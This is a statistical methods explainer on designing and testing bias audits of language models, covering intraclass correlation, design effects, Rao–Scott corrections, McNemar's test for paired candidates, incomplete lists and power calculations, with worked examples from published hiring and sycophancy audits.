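A repeated list wouldn't break independence, because each list is drawn independently of the earlier ones. At temperature 0 the model works like a fixed rule that turns a list into a choice, so independent lists give independent choices. The probability of choosing a White name is then the proportion of the 61 million lists on which the model would choose one. This probability is the same in every trial, as the multinomial distribution requires.

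This holds even though each name appears in about five of the 200 trials and some names may be chosen much more often than others. For conclusions about this pool of names, the ordinary chi-square test already accounts for this, because each trial draws a new sample from the pool.

The model must also stay the same throughout the audit. Providers sometimes update a model without notice, a risk noted in Lin's workflow, and an update partway through would change the probabilities. Sending the trials for all occupations in random order keeps an update from being mistaken for a difference between occupations.

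### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Most audits with repeated prompts fall between complete repetition and full independence. To measure where an audit falls, statisticians group related trials into clusters, such as all the answers to one list. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. For the choice of a White name, it equals the variance of that choice's probability across clusters, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to choose the White name from every list, and 1 if it always answers a given list the same way.

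The effect on precision follows from adding up variances. Score a trial as 1 if the model chooses the White name and 0 if it doesn't, so that each trial has variance v = p(1 − p). A cluster of m trials has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. The variance of its total is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of a selection share. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. If the correlation is negative, as it can be when an auditor shows the same pair of candidates in both orders, the design effect is below 1.

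*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a real audit of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy, in eight variants of Google's Gemini models. Keough gave each variant the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions and collected 8,830 scored answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the 8,830 answers gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Temkit's experiment had a lower correlation but far more observations per item, so its design effect was larger.

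| Data | Clusters | Average per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Observations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lists at temperature 0 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Keough | 350 | 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | about 1,716 |
| Temkit | 63 | 133 | 0.066 | 9.7 | 8,387 | about 870 |

For three question sets, Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 1.2, 3.5 and 9.3. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one set of tests, counting the answers separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

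The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this kind of error pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984). It means testing a hypothesis with observations that are not independent replicates, for example by counting many animals in one field plot as if each came from its own plot. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 published experiments, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. An auditor makes the same mistake by pooling 20 answers to each of ten lists and treating them as 200 independent trials.

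A design effect applies to one estimate, not a whole dataset. Keough's original test of differences between three Gemini generations treated all answers as independent and gave a statistic of 293.57. Dividing by the design effect of 5.15 would reduce it to 57. But all three generations answered the same prompts, so comparing them within each prompt removes much of the variation between prompts. Keough's within-prompt test gave a statistic of 243.49, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³.

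### Correcting the chi-square statistic

If dependence between answers multiplies the variance of every group's share by the same factor, called the design effect, it multiplies the average chi-square statistic by that factor too. The simple correction is to divide the statistic by the design effect and compare the result with the usual threshold.

GPT-3.5's choices among male social workers gave a chi-square statistic of 8.76 (p ≈ 0.03). If those choices had come from 40 lists with five answers each and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which would reduce the statistic to 4.87 and raise the p-value to 0.18. For police officers, the statistic was 248.28, so the design effect would have to exceed 31 before the result lost significance.

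The groups may have different design effects, a case J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott dealt with in *The Analysis of Categorical Data from Complex Sample Surveys* (1981). They showed that with dependent data the chi-square statistic behaves like a weighted sum of squared independent standard normal variables. With four groups, the sum has three weights, each the design effect for a particular contrast between groups. For independent trials, all three weights are 1 and the sum follows the ordinary chi-square distribution.

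The first-order Rao–Scott correction divides the statistic by the average weight. When the shares are close to 1/k, this is roughly the average of the k groups' own design effects, so the auditor only needs to estimate one design effect per group. With equal numbers of answers per list, the steps for White names are:

1. Calculate the White share separately for each list.
2. Divide the variance of these shares by the number of lists, which gives the variance of the overall share.
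3. Divide the result by p(1 − p)/n, the variance that independent trials would give.

The first-order correction fixes the statistic's average but not always its spread. Suppose the lists differ only in how strongly they favour the White name, while the other three groups split the remaining choices equally. If the design effect is 10 for the White share, it is 2 for each of the others, and the average is 4. The three weights are 10, 1 and 1. After the statistic is divided by 4, a test at the 0.05 level still gives false alarms about 9% of the time. A second-order correction also adjusts the degrees of freedom, here from 3 to about 1.4, but it requires both the variances of the groups' shares and the covariances between them.

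Both versions need a fair number of clusters. According to Lin's workflow, common corrections for clustering can be too lenient with fewer than roughly 20 clusters and become highly unreliable with fewer than five. Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter minimum of about 50. An auditor who uses one list for all 200 trials cannot correct for clustering at all, because a single cluster contains no information about how lists differ.

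### Names as a random sample

Readers usually want to know about White or Black names in general, not only the 40 an auditor happened to use. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this issue in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers would compare, say, 20 nouns with 20 verbs and test whether the difference held across the people who read them. Such a test shows that new readers would probably respond the same way to those 40 words, but not that other nouns and verbs would give the same result. Clark argued that the analysis should treat words as a sample too, which researchers now often do with mixed-effects models.

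For an audit, the size of the problem depends on how much names differ. Assume that individual White names have different chances of selection, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the White selection share over n trials then has two parts:

- The variance from trials is 0.25 × 0.75/n = 0.1875/n, and it shrinks as the audit grows.
- The variance from names is 0.2²/40 = 0.001, and it stays the same however many trials the auditor runs with those 40 names.

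| Trials | Variance from trials | Variance from names | Total relative to trials alone | Standard error, trials alone | Standard error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00094 | 0.00100 | 2.1 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00100 | 11.7 | 1.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00100 | 108 | 0.3 points | 3.2 points |

Variation between names roughly doubles the variance at 200 trials and multiplies it by about 12 at 2,000. With 40 names per group, an unlimited number of trials would give only as much information about White names in general as about 188 independent trials. Using 400 names with 2,000 trials would reduce the variance multiplier to 2.1.

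The table covers only the choice of White names. The other three groups' names are also samples, and a Hispanic name that the model favors lowers the White name's chances. If names in all groups vary equally, and each name's advantage lowers the other three groups' chances equally, the factors rise to about 2.4 and 15.

Applying the factor of 2.4 to GPT-3.5's choices among male names leaves a significant result in 36 of the 38 occupations that had one. The exceptions are social workers, with a corrected statistic of 3.6, and composers, whose statistic falls from 16.8 to 6.9 (p ≈ 0.07). In most other occupations, the imbalance is far too large for this amount of name variation to explain.

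The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, which an auditor can check by calculating how often the model chose each name when that name was on the list. The auditor must subtract the chance variance from the variance of those rates, because a name that appears five times has a standard error of about 0.19 from chance alone.

Conclusions about a fixed list of names are enough when those are the only names of interest. An employer might test a model on the names of its actual applicants, or a regulator might ask only whether a model treats the names in a published set equally. Wang makes the same exception for a driving test with public questions, where only variation in the answers to those questions counts as noise. A significant result for a fixed list is also enough to show that the model does not choose equally among those names.

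*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the need for a correction depends on the study's design, not simply on whether outcomes within a cluster are correlated. One reason to adjust is that researchers sampled the clusters from a larger population. This applies to Nghiem and colleagues, who drew most of their names at random from a larger set of eligible names. The voter records had too few suitable names for Hispanic men and for Asian men and women, so the researchers added some from mortgage records. The variance from names is smaller when the sample includes a larger share of the eligible names. For example, drawing 40 names from a population of 80 halves it.

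### Should the unit be the call, the prompt, the name or the model?

Published advice on the unit of analysis seems to conflict. Miller calculates standard errors across questions, after averaging any repeated answers to each one. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, use the named entity as the unit. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into prepared sentences, which produced 1.9 billion data points, and averaged the scores for each name before testing. The largest of the three sets had 1,200 names, so a test had at most 1,200 observations instead of hundreds of millions.

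In Lin's workflow, the unit depends on the study design. It is the prompt when a study tests different wordings, the session when it repeats runs, and the model when it compares several models. These recommendations are compatible because each unit supports a different conclusion.

| Unit | What the auditor samples independently | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Answers to one list | This model chooses unequally from this list |
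| Prompt | Lists drawn from a fixed pool of names | This model chooses unequally across the pool |
| Name | Names from a larger population | This model chooses unequally among names of this kind |
| Model | Models from a larger population | Models of this kind tend to choose unequally |

Each call in Nghiem and colleagues' audit has its own list, so each call is a separate prompt, and 200 is the right number of trials for a conclusion about the pool of names. For a conclusion about names in general, the auditor should use the name as the unit or widen the error as above. The audit covers only two models, so it can't support a statistical conclusion about language models in general. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive. Didenko and colleagues warn that even with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level can give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

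The choice of unit also determines what an audit should publish. Readers can repeat the ordinary chi-square test with only the counts by group, but they can't tell from those counts how much names or lists differ. If the auditor releases the full list and the model's choice for every trial, readers can estimate the correlations and test the broader conclusions.

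## Which test fits candidates compared in pairs or shown twice?

The chi-square test described so far fits audits in which every list contains a candidate from each group and the auditor uses each list once. Many audits use other designs. When there are only two groups, researchers sometimes apply a test meant for two separate samples, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When an auditor shows the same pair of candidates twice, or leaves some groups off each list, the counts usually vary less than the test assumes, so the auditor can miss real differences.

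### Two shares from one set of choices

In Rozado's hiring study, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid choices and the man in 43.1%. Rozado compared the two percentages with a two-proportion z-test and reported z = 33.99.

That test compares rates from two separate samples, such as the loan approval rates of 500 men and 500 women who applied independently. Rozado has only one sample, because each time a model chose a woman, it passed over a man. The men's share is therefore always 100% minus the women's share and adds no information.

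Let p be the women's share of n independent choices. The women's and men's shares each have variance p(1 − p)/n, and the two-sample formula adds these to give 2p(1 − p)/n for the gap between the shares. But the gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the correct variance is 4p(1 − p)/n. The formula therefore gives half the correct variance, which makes z too large by a factor of √2.

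Dividing 33.99 by √2 gives 24.0, and squaring that gives a chi-square statistic for equal selection of about 578 on 1 degree of freedom. The p-value rises from about 10⁻²⁵³ to about 10⁻¹²⁷, which should not change the conclusion that the models favoured women.

In a small audit, the error can change the conclusion. If a model chooses the woman in 111 of 200 trials, the two-sample test gives z = 2.20 and p ≈ 0.03, while the one-sample test gives z = 1.56 and p ≈ 0.12. An auditor using the two-sample test at the 0.05 level would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time if the model chose men and women with equal probability.

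Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, used a one-sample test for a similar question. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, and an exact binomial test against 50% gave p = 0.0019. The two-sample formula would have given z = 4.50 and p ≈ 0.000007.

The same slip affects Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions. Rozado compares women's 56.9% with men's 43.1%, reports h = 0.28, and calls the effect small to medium. Measured from 50%, h is 0.14. Yin and colleagues measure from 50% and report h = 0.29 for Taylor's 64%. The two reported values are nearly equal even though Taylor's lead was twice as large.

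Rozado also tested each model separately. With about 1,400 choices per model and no correction for multiple tests, a preference is significant above a share of 51.9% in the two-sample test and 52.6% in the one-sample test. The difference matters most for the follow-up that replaced names with neutral labels, where the average share for "Candidate A" was 52.3%, between the two thresholds. Rozado reports that 12 of the 22 models significantly preferred "Candidate A". That count could be too high, although showing each pair twice tends to make it too low.

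The inflation is smaller with more than two groups. If two groups' shares come from the same lists but are compared as if they came from separate samples, then near equal selection z is too large by a factor of √(k/(k − 1)) for k groups, or about 15% for four-name lists. The simple remedy is to keep only the trials in which the model chose one of the two groups and test whether they split evenly.

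### When the same pair appears twice

Rozado showed each pair of CVs, X and Y, twice and exchanged the names between showings. The man's name was on X in the first showing and on Y in the second.

When two CVs are shown twice with the male and female names swapped, a model that chooses on CV quality picks the same CV both times, and so selects one man and one woman. A model that always picks the first-listed candidate does the same, because the CVs stay in the same order. If either rule governed every choice, women would be selected exactly half the time, with no chance variation. The ordinary chi-square test nevertheless assumes as much variation as in 30,690 coin tosses.

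A pair is informative only if the name changed the outcome. If X wins only under the woman's name, the woman has won both showings, and if X wins only under the man's name, the man has won both. McNemar's test compares the numbers of these two kinds of pair and ignores the rest. The table gives an invented example with 100 pairs and 200 choices.

| | X wins under the man's name | X loses under the man's name |
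|---|---|---|
| **X wins under the woman's name** | 42 (X both times) | 15 (woman both times) |
| **X loses under the woman's name** | 5 (man both times) | 38 (Y both times) |

Statisticians call the 15 and the 5 discordant pairs. If gender has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour the woman or the man. Writing b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5.00,

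which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom, so p ≈ 0.03. The ordinary test uses the totals instead. Women won 42 + 38 + 2 × 15 = 110 choices and men won 90, which gives a statistic of 2.00 and p ≈ 0.16. It misses the difference because it counts the 80 pairs in which the CV or its position decided the outcome as if they were 160 coin tosses.

The layout of the table determines what McNemar's test measures. If the rows give the gender chosen in the first showing and the columns give the gender chosen in the second, the pairs in which one gender won twice lie on the diagonal, which the test ignores. The test then checks whether women won more often in the first showing than in the second, not whether the model favours women.

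### How far the ordinary test is off

McNemar's statistic equals the ordinary statistic divided by 2d, where d is the proportion of pairs in which the same gender won both times. The design effect for the women's share under equal selection is therefore 2d. In the example, d is 0.2, so McNemar's statistic is 2.00/0.4 = 5.00. The two statistics are equal when d is one half, as it would be if the model made each choice by tossing a fair coin.

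When d is above one half, the ordinary test gives too many false alarms. This can happen if a model's choices depend more on particular names than on CVs, because the same name then wins both times. Suppose the same name wins twice in all 100 pairs, with women winning 57 pairs and men 43. The ordinary test counts 114 choices against 86 and gives a statistic of 3.92, with p just under 0.05. McNemar's test gives 1.96, with p ≈ 0.16. The results differ because there were only 100 separate contests, and the ordinary test also counts the second showings, which repeated their results.

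Rozado does not report how many pairs were discordant, meaning that the same gender won twice, so readers cannot calculate McNemar's statistic from the article. The published shares still limit its possible values. If all the choices belong to complete pairs, there were about 15,345 pairs, and women won twice in about 2,105 more of them than men did. So at least that many pairs, or about 14%, were discordant.

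In each discordant pair, the same name wins both showings but changes places between them, so exactly one of the two choices is for the second-listed candidate. Models chose the second-listed candidate in 36.5% of all choices, so at most twice that share, or 73%, of pairs were discordant.

| Pairs in which the same gender won twice | McNemar's z for Rozado's main result |
|---|---|
| 14% (minimum) | 46 |
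| 25% | 34 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 73% (maximum) | 20 |

The preference for women is very strong throughout this range. At 25%, the errors from using the two-sample formula and from ignoring the pairs cancel out, so the published value of 33.99 happens to be correct. The choice of test could matter more in the results for single models and professions, which have smaller samples. Carpenters are the only profession without a significant preference, so their test is an obvious one to rerun with the paired data.

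### Small numbers of discordant pairs

McNemar's test depends on the number of discordant pairs, which may be small even in a large audit. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with 161 patients. Sixteen improved after treatment, six got worse and the other 139 stayed the same. The ordinary version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.033, while an exact binomial version gives p = 0.053.

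The exact version is too cautious. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal level of 5%. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. The ordinary test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value when the split is uneven. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it had nearly as much power as the ordinary test.

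In the invented example, with 15 and 5 discordant pairs, the exact p-value is 0.041 and the mid-p value is 0.027. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against both the exact test and the continuity-corrected McNemar test that some textbooks teach.

McNemar's test also suits audits in which a model accepts or rejects each applicant separately. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models two versions of the same loan application, résumé or university application, and changed one attribute between versions. They compared the number of cases where only the first version succeeded with the number where only the second did. For 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷).

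Those figures imply that the religious affiliation changed the decision in only about 350 of the 2,500 applications. A two-sample test that ignored the pairing would have had much less power, giving z ≈ 2.6 instead of about 4.9 if the model approved about half of all applications. The two-sample formula is conservative here because the versions received separate decisions and the model could approve both.

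### Pairs shown in both orders

Some auditors keep each name attached to its CV and reverse the order of the candidates instead. A model that chooses by position still picks one man and one woman, but a model that chooses the better CV picks the same person, and so the same gender, twice, which produces a discordant pair. McNemar's test remains valid if the auditor assigned the names to the CVs at random, but exchanging the names usually makes the test more sensitive because differences in CV quality then no longer produce discordant pairs.

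A strong position effect can leave few discordant pairs, those in which the same candidate wins in both orders. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. If each pair appeared in both orders, at most 2 × 7.2% = 14.4% of pairs could be discordant. The ordinary chi-square statistic would then be less than 30% of McNemar's.

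McNemar's statistic is undefined when there are no discordant pairs. Yin and colleagues found nearly this result when they asked three models to choose between paint colours at temperature 0. Within each group of similar colours, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time. A model that chooses the same position after the colours are swapped may be indifferent, or its preference may be too weak to overcome its position bias.

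Raising the temperature can distinguish them. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that values two options at 5 and 5.1 and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first option. They represent a higher temperature as random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction. The model then picks the better option 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% of the time when it comes second. If the pair is shown 100 times in each order, the model would pick the better option in both orders about 33 times and the other option in both orders about 8 times, which is enough for McNemar's test to detect the preference. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour group showed a significant preference.

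### Lists that leave out some groups

An auditor who wants to compare four groups may show only two candidates at a time. Suppose each list contains m of the k groups and the design is balanced, meaning that every group appears equally often and every pair of groups appears together equally often. In 600 trials with k = 4 and m = 2, each group appears 300 times. A model that ignores group chooses each group in half of its appearances on average, so the expected count is 150, the same as when every list includes all four groups.

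Each group's count varies less with balanced pairs than with complete lists. With complete lists, each group has a 1/4 chance of winning each of 600 trials, so its count has a variance of 600 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 112.5. With balanced pairs, it has a 1/2 chance in 300 trials and no chance in the other 300, so the variance is 300 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 75.

In general, for n trials:

1. Each group appears on nm/k lists and wins each with probability 1/m, so its expected count is n/k.
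2. Its variance is (nm/k) × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m), which equals (n/k) × (m − 1)/m.
3. Each group's term in the chi-square statistic therefore averages (m − 1)/m, and the k terms together average k(m − 1)/m.
4. With complete lists the average is k − 1, so incomplete lists multiply it by

k(m − 1) / [m(k − 1)].

Because the design is balanced, the counts for any two groups also have the same covariance. The scaled deviations therefore have equal variance in every direction that keeps their sum at zero. As a result, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom multiplied by this factor, which shrinks it. The auditor can divide the statistic by the factor and use the ordinary threshold, or multiply the threshold by the factor.

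| Groups | Shown per list | Factor | Correct 0.05 threshold | False alarms with the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 5.21 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 6.95 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 8.04 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.86 | 12.06 | 2.2% |

The corrected statistic equals the statistic from Durbin's test, which is meant for balanced designs in which each judge ranks only some of the items. A forced choice is a ranking with the chosen candidate first and the others tied for second, so software for Durbin's test that handles ties will apply the correction automatically. When every list contains all k groups, the correction factor is 1 and the result is the ordinary chi-square statistic.

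The factor is also 1 if the auditor draws the groups for each list independently at random. The number of times each group appears then varies by chance, which in the example with 600 trials adds 37.5 to the variance of each count and brings it back to 112.5. An auditor can remove this extra variation by setting each group's expected count to its actual number of appearances divided by m. The statistic then needs roughly the same correction as in a balanced design.

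### A study with two of four races per list

In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Mahammed Kamruzzaman and Gene Louis Kim used the 320 names from the audit by Nghiem and colleagues and 16 occupations with similar employment rates for people with and without disabilities. Their third experiment compared candidates in pairs. Each prompt described two candidates of the same gender but different races, both of whom disclosed a current or past disability, and described their qualifications as similar.

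The researchers tested five models in each occupation, comparing how many times each model chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates. Their p-values match the ordinary chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Of the 80 tests, 76 were significant, with a smallest statistic of 23.5, so correcting for incomplete lists would not change those results. The four nonsignificant results all came from Qwen2.5-7B.

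If the pairs of races were balanced, the factor is 2/3 and each statistic should be 1.5 times as large:

| Occupation | Reported statistic | Reported p | Statistic if balanced | p if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 7.29 | 0.063 | 10.9 | 0.012 |
| Customer service representative | 7.10 | 0.069 | 10.7 | 0.014 |
| Insurance sales agent | 4.86 | 0.182 | 7.3 | 0.063 |
| Cashier | 2.71 | 0.439 | 4.1 | 0.25 |

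Two of the four results would become significant at the 0.05 level. This would weaken the study's finding that Qwen's choices in these four occupations differed significantly by race only when the profiles left out disability. That contrast would remain only for insurance agents and cashiers.

The article does not state how often each pair of races appeared. Its total of 307,000 samples fits a balanced design, since 16 occupations, two genders, six pairs of races and every combination of 40 names with 40 names make 307,200. The match is only suggestive, because the same calculation gives four times the reported number of samples for the study's gender experiment. Anyone relying on the corrected values should first count the pairs in the released dataset.

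Even if the correction is right, the differences are tiny. If there were 307,200 samples in total, each occupation would have 19,200 choices, and a statistic of 7.29 would mean that shares typically differ from 25% by about half a percentage point. Differences between individual names could easily explain gaps that small, so the result would be weak evidence about racial groups beyond the names in the study.

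If the pairs were not balanced, no single factor is correct. The auditor can instead simulate the null hypothesis by choosing one candidate at random from each original list and recalculating the statistic, with expected counts based on how often each group actually appeared. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is approximately the proportion of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one.

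## How many trials does each occupation need?

Power is the probability that a test rejects equal selection when the model deviates from it by a stated amount. With 200 trials and four groups, the chi-square test has 80% power against a model that picks one group about 35% of the time instead of 25%. Its power falls to about 25% if the model picks that group 30% of the time. The number of trials an occupation needs therefore depends on how small a preference the auditor wants to detect.

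### From a preference to the chance of detecting it

The calculation starts with the effect size w, which measures deviation from the baseline without growing with the number of trials. If the model chooses group i with probability pᵢ, then

w² = sum over groups of (pᵢ − 1/k)² / (1/k).

This is the chi-square formula with probabilities in place of counts. Suppose the model gives one group a share of p and splits the rest equally. Each other group then falls short by (p − 1/k)/(k − 1), and the formula simplifies to

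w = (kp − 1) / √(k − 1).

If a model chooses one of four groups 35% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other three, w is 0.4/√3 = 0.23. An equal split gives the smallest w for a given top share, so it is the hardest case to detect. Shares of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15% give a w of 0.28.

Under the baseline, the scaled deviations for four groups form a cloud of points centred on the origin in three dimensions. The test rejects when the observed point lies more than √7.815, or about 2.8, from the origin. A real preference shifts the centre of the cloud by w√n. The statistic then approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality λ = nw², the square of that shift. Power is the proportion of the shifted cloud that lies farther from the origin than the rejection threshold.

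For four groups at the 5% level, power reaches 80% when λ is 10.90. With 200 trials, that requires a w of 0.233, or a share of 35.1%. This is the design's minimum detectable effect, the smallest deviation it detects with 80% power. An auditor who runs 40 tests will usually want a stricter level. At 0.05/40 = 0.00125, the threshold for the statistic rises from 7.81 to 15.79, the required λ to 20.97, and the minimum detectable share to 39.0%.

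For eight groups, the required λ is 14.35 at the 5% level and 26.14 at the stricter level. With 400 trials, the minimum detectable shares are 18.8% and 21.0%, against a baseline of 12.5%. The next table reverses the calculation, giving the number of trials needed for 80% power. Any statistics package with the noncentral chi-square distribution will reproduce it.

| Groups | Favoured group's share | w | Trials at 0.05 | Trials at 0.00125 |
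|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.346 | 91 | 175 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.231 | 205 | 394 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.115 | 818 | 1,573 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.046 | 5,111 | 9,830 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.227 | 280 | 509 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.076 | 2,512 | 4,574 |

Halving the surplus over the baseline quadruples the number of trials, because λ depends on the square of the surplus.

An observed share can be significant even if it is below the minimum detectable share. In 200 trials, counts of 68, 44, 44 and 44 are uneven enough to reject equal selection, though the top share is 34%. But a model whose true top share is 34% will often produce more even counts than these, and about 31% of audits would fail to reject equal selection.

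In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, 200 trials were more than enough to find the preference for White police officers, whose share was 72%. The nonsignificant results for male poets and singers are less informative. They make a very large preference unlikely, but a model that chose one group 30% of the time would also get a nonsignificant result about three times in four.

### Why the expected count per group matters

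Auditors sometimes keep the expected count constant when they add groups, as Nghiem and colleagues did with 200 trials for four groups and 400 for eight. The test does not stay equally sensitive. If the favoured group's share is (1 + r)/k, where r is its relative surplus, and E is the expected count per group, then

λ = E × r² × k/(k − 1).

With an expected count of 50 per group, the test has 80% power to detect a surplus of 28% with two groups, 40% with four and 50% with eight. To detect a 40% surplus among eight groups with the same power, the auditor would need about 628 trials, which gives an expected count of 78.5 per group.

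The expected count also affects how well the smooth chi-square curve matches a statistic that takes only discrete values. Statisticians usually trace the rule of thumb that each group should have an expected count of at least five to *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit* (Cochran, 1952). Cochran acknowledged that the number seemed arbitrary.

Later evidence suggests that the rule is stricter than necessary when every group has the same expected count. In *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, Koehler and Larntz (1978) simulated 2,500 sets of counts for each of many combinations of sample size, number of groups and baseline. With equal probabilities, they found the approximation reasonably adequate with at least three groups (k), at least ten trials (n), and n²/k of at least 10. Twenty trials over eight groups meet all three conditions, with n²/k equal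 to 50, even though the expected count is only 2.5 per group.

The auditor can also avoid the approximation by using an exact multinomial test, which lists every possible set of counts and adds up the baseline probabilities of those with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The table compares the two methods in very small samples. The first row is an example from *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, about whether people tear a ligament more often in the right knee or the left.

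| Groups | Trials | Expected count | Observed counts | χ² | Chi-square p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 9, 2 | 4.45 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 8.40 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14.00 | 0.051 | 0.059 |

The first design meets the rule of five and the other two don't, yet the chi-square approximation is worst in the first because, with only two groups, the possible values of the statistic are far apart. At a nominal 5%, the test's true false-alarm rate is 6.5% in the first design, 3.7% in the second and 3.5% in the third.

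The second row has the same number of trials as ten lists counted once each. Despite the low expected count, the approximation is good enough there, and the real problem with ten lists is power. The model would have to choose one group about 74% of the time for the test to have 80% power. (The noncentral formula gives 70%, which is slightly optimistic because it is itself a large-sample approximation.)

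Listing all the outcomes becomes impractical as the numbers of trials and groups grow. There are 286 ways to divide ten trials among four groups, about 1.4 million ways to divide 200 among four, and hundreds of trillions of ways to divide 400 among eight. A simulated test instead draws random sets of counts from the baseline. If b of B simulated statistics are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 10,000 draws, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

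Simulation is more important when the baseline is unequal, for example when it reflects an applicant pool with several small groups. Koehler and Larntz found that the chi-square test can reject too often when many expected counts are small and unequal. They also found that the likelihood-ratio test (G-test), which some software offers as an alternative, is less reliable in sparse data. With 100 groups and an expected count of five in each, the G-test's false-alarm rate was 12.6% instead of the nominal 5%.

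### How dependence lowers power

When trials depend on one another, the auditor should replace n in the power formula with the effective sample size, so that λ is the effective sample size times w². A design effect of 1.8 reduces 200 trials to an effective 111 and raises the minimum detectable share among four groups from 35.1% to 38.6%. This assumes that the auditor also corrects the test for dependence.

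When observations are dependent, a sample that looks more than large enough can have too little power. In the experiment on earlier messages in a conversation, Temkit reports more than 99% power to detect a standardized effect of 0.10, at a significance level corrected for 22 tests, if all 8,387 observations are independent. Temkit calls this figure an overstatement. At the effective sample size of about 870, power for the same effect is only about 46%.

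### How two recent audits report their sensitivity

Arcuschin and colleagues changed one attribute of an application and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their table of minimum detectable effects for McNemar's test assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant.

| Pairs | Minimum detectable difference at 0.05 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
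| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

A formula reproduces these values. The minimum detectable difference is about (z₁ + z₂) × √(d/n), where d is the discordant share and n is the number of pairs. The two-sided critical value z₁ is 1.96 at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With 200 pairs and a discordant share of 0.2, this gives 2.80 × √(0.2/200) = 0.089.

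Arcuschin and colleagues tested 30 to 190 attributes per model, so they used corrected significance levels between 0.0003 and 0.0016. They reported a typical minimum detectable difference of 4 to 5 percentage points, but some of their significant differences were as small as 1.5 points. They attribute the smallest differences to larger samples or less stringent corrections. The share of discordant pairs probably matters too, since it ranged from 5% to 20% in their data. At 5%, 2,500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 1.8 points at the 0.001 level. An auditor planning a paired design should therefore estimate the discordant share in a pilot rather than assume 20%.

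The same audit began with about 200 inputs per attribute and doubled the number at each stage. Checking an ordinary p-value after each stage and stopping at the first value below 0.05 would produce too many false positives, so the researchers used stricter thresholds in the early stages. Under their rule, a test with an overall significance level of 0.05 would need a p-value below about 0.006 to stop halfway through. Once an attribute had at least 25 discordant pairs, they also dropped it if its chance of eventually reaching significance was below 1%. The two rules reduced the number of model calls by about a third.

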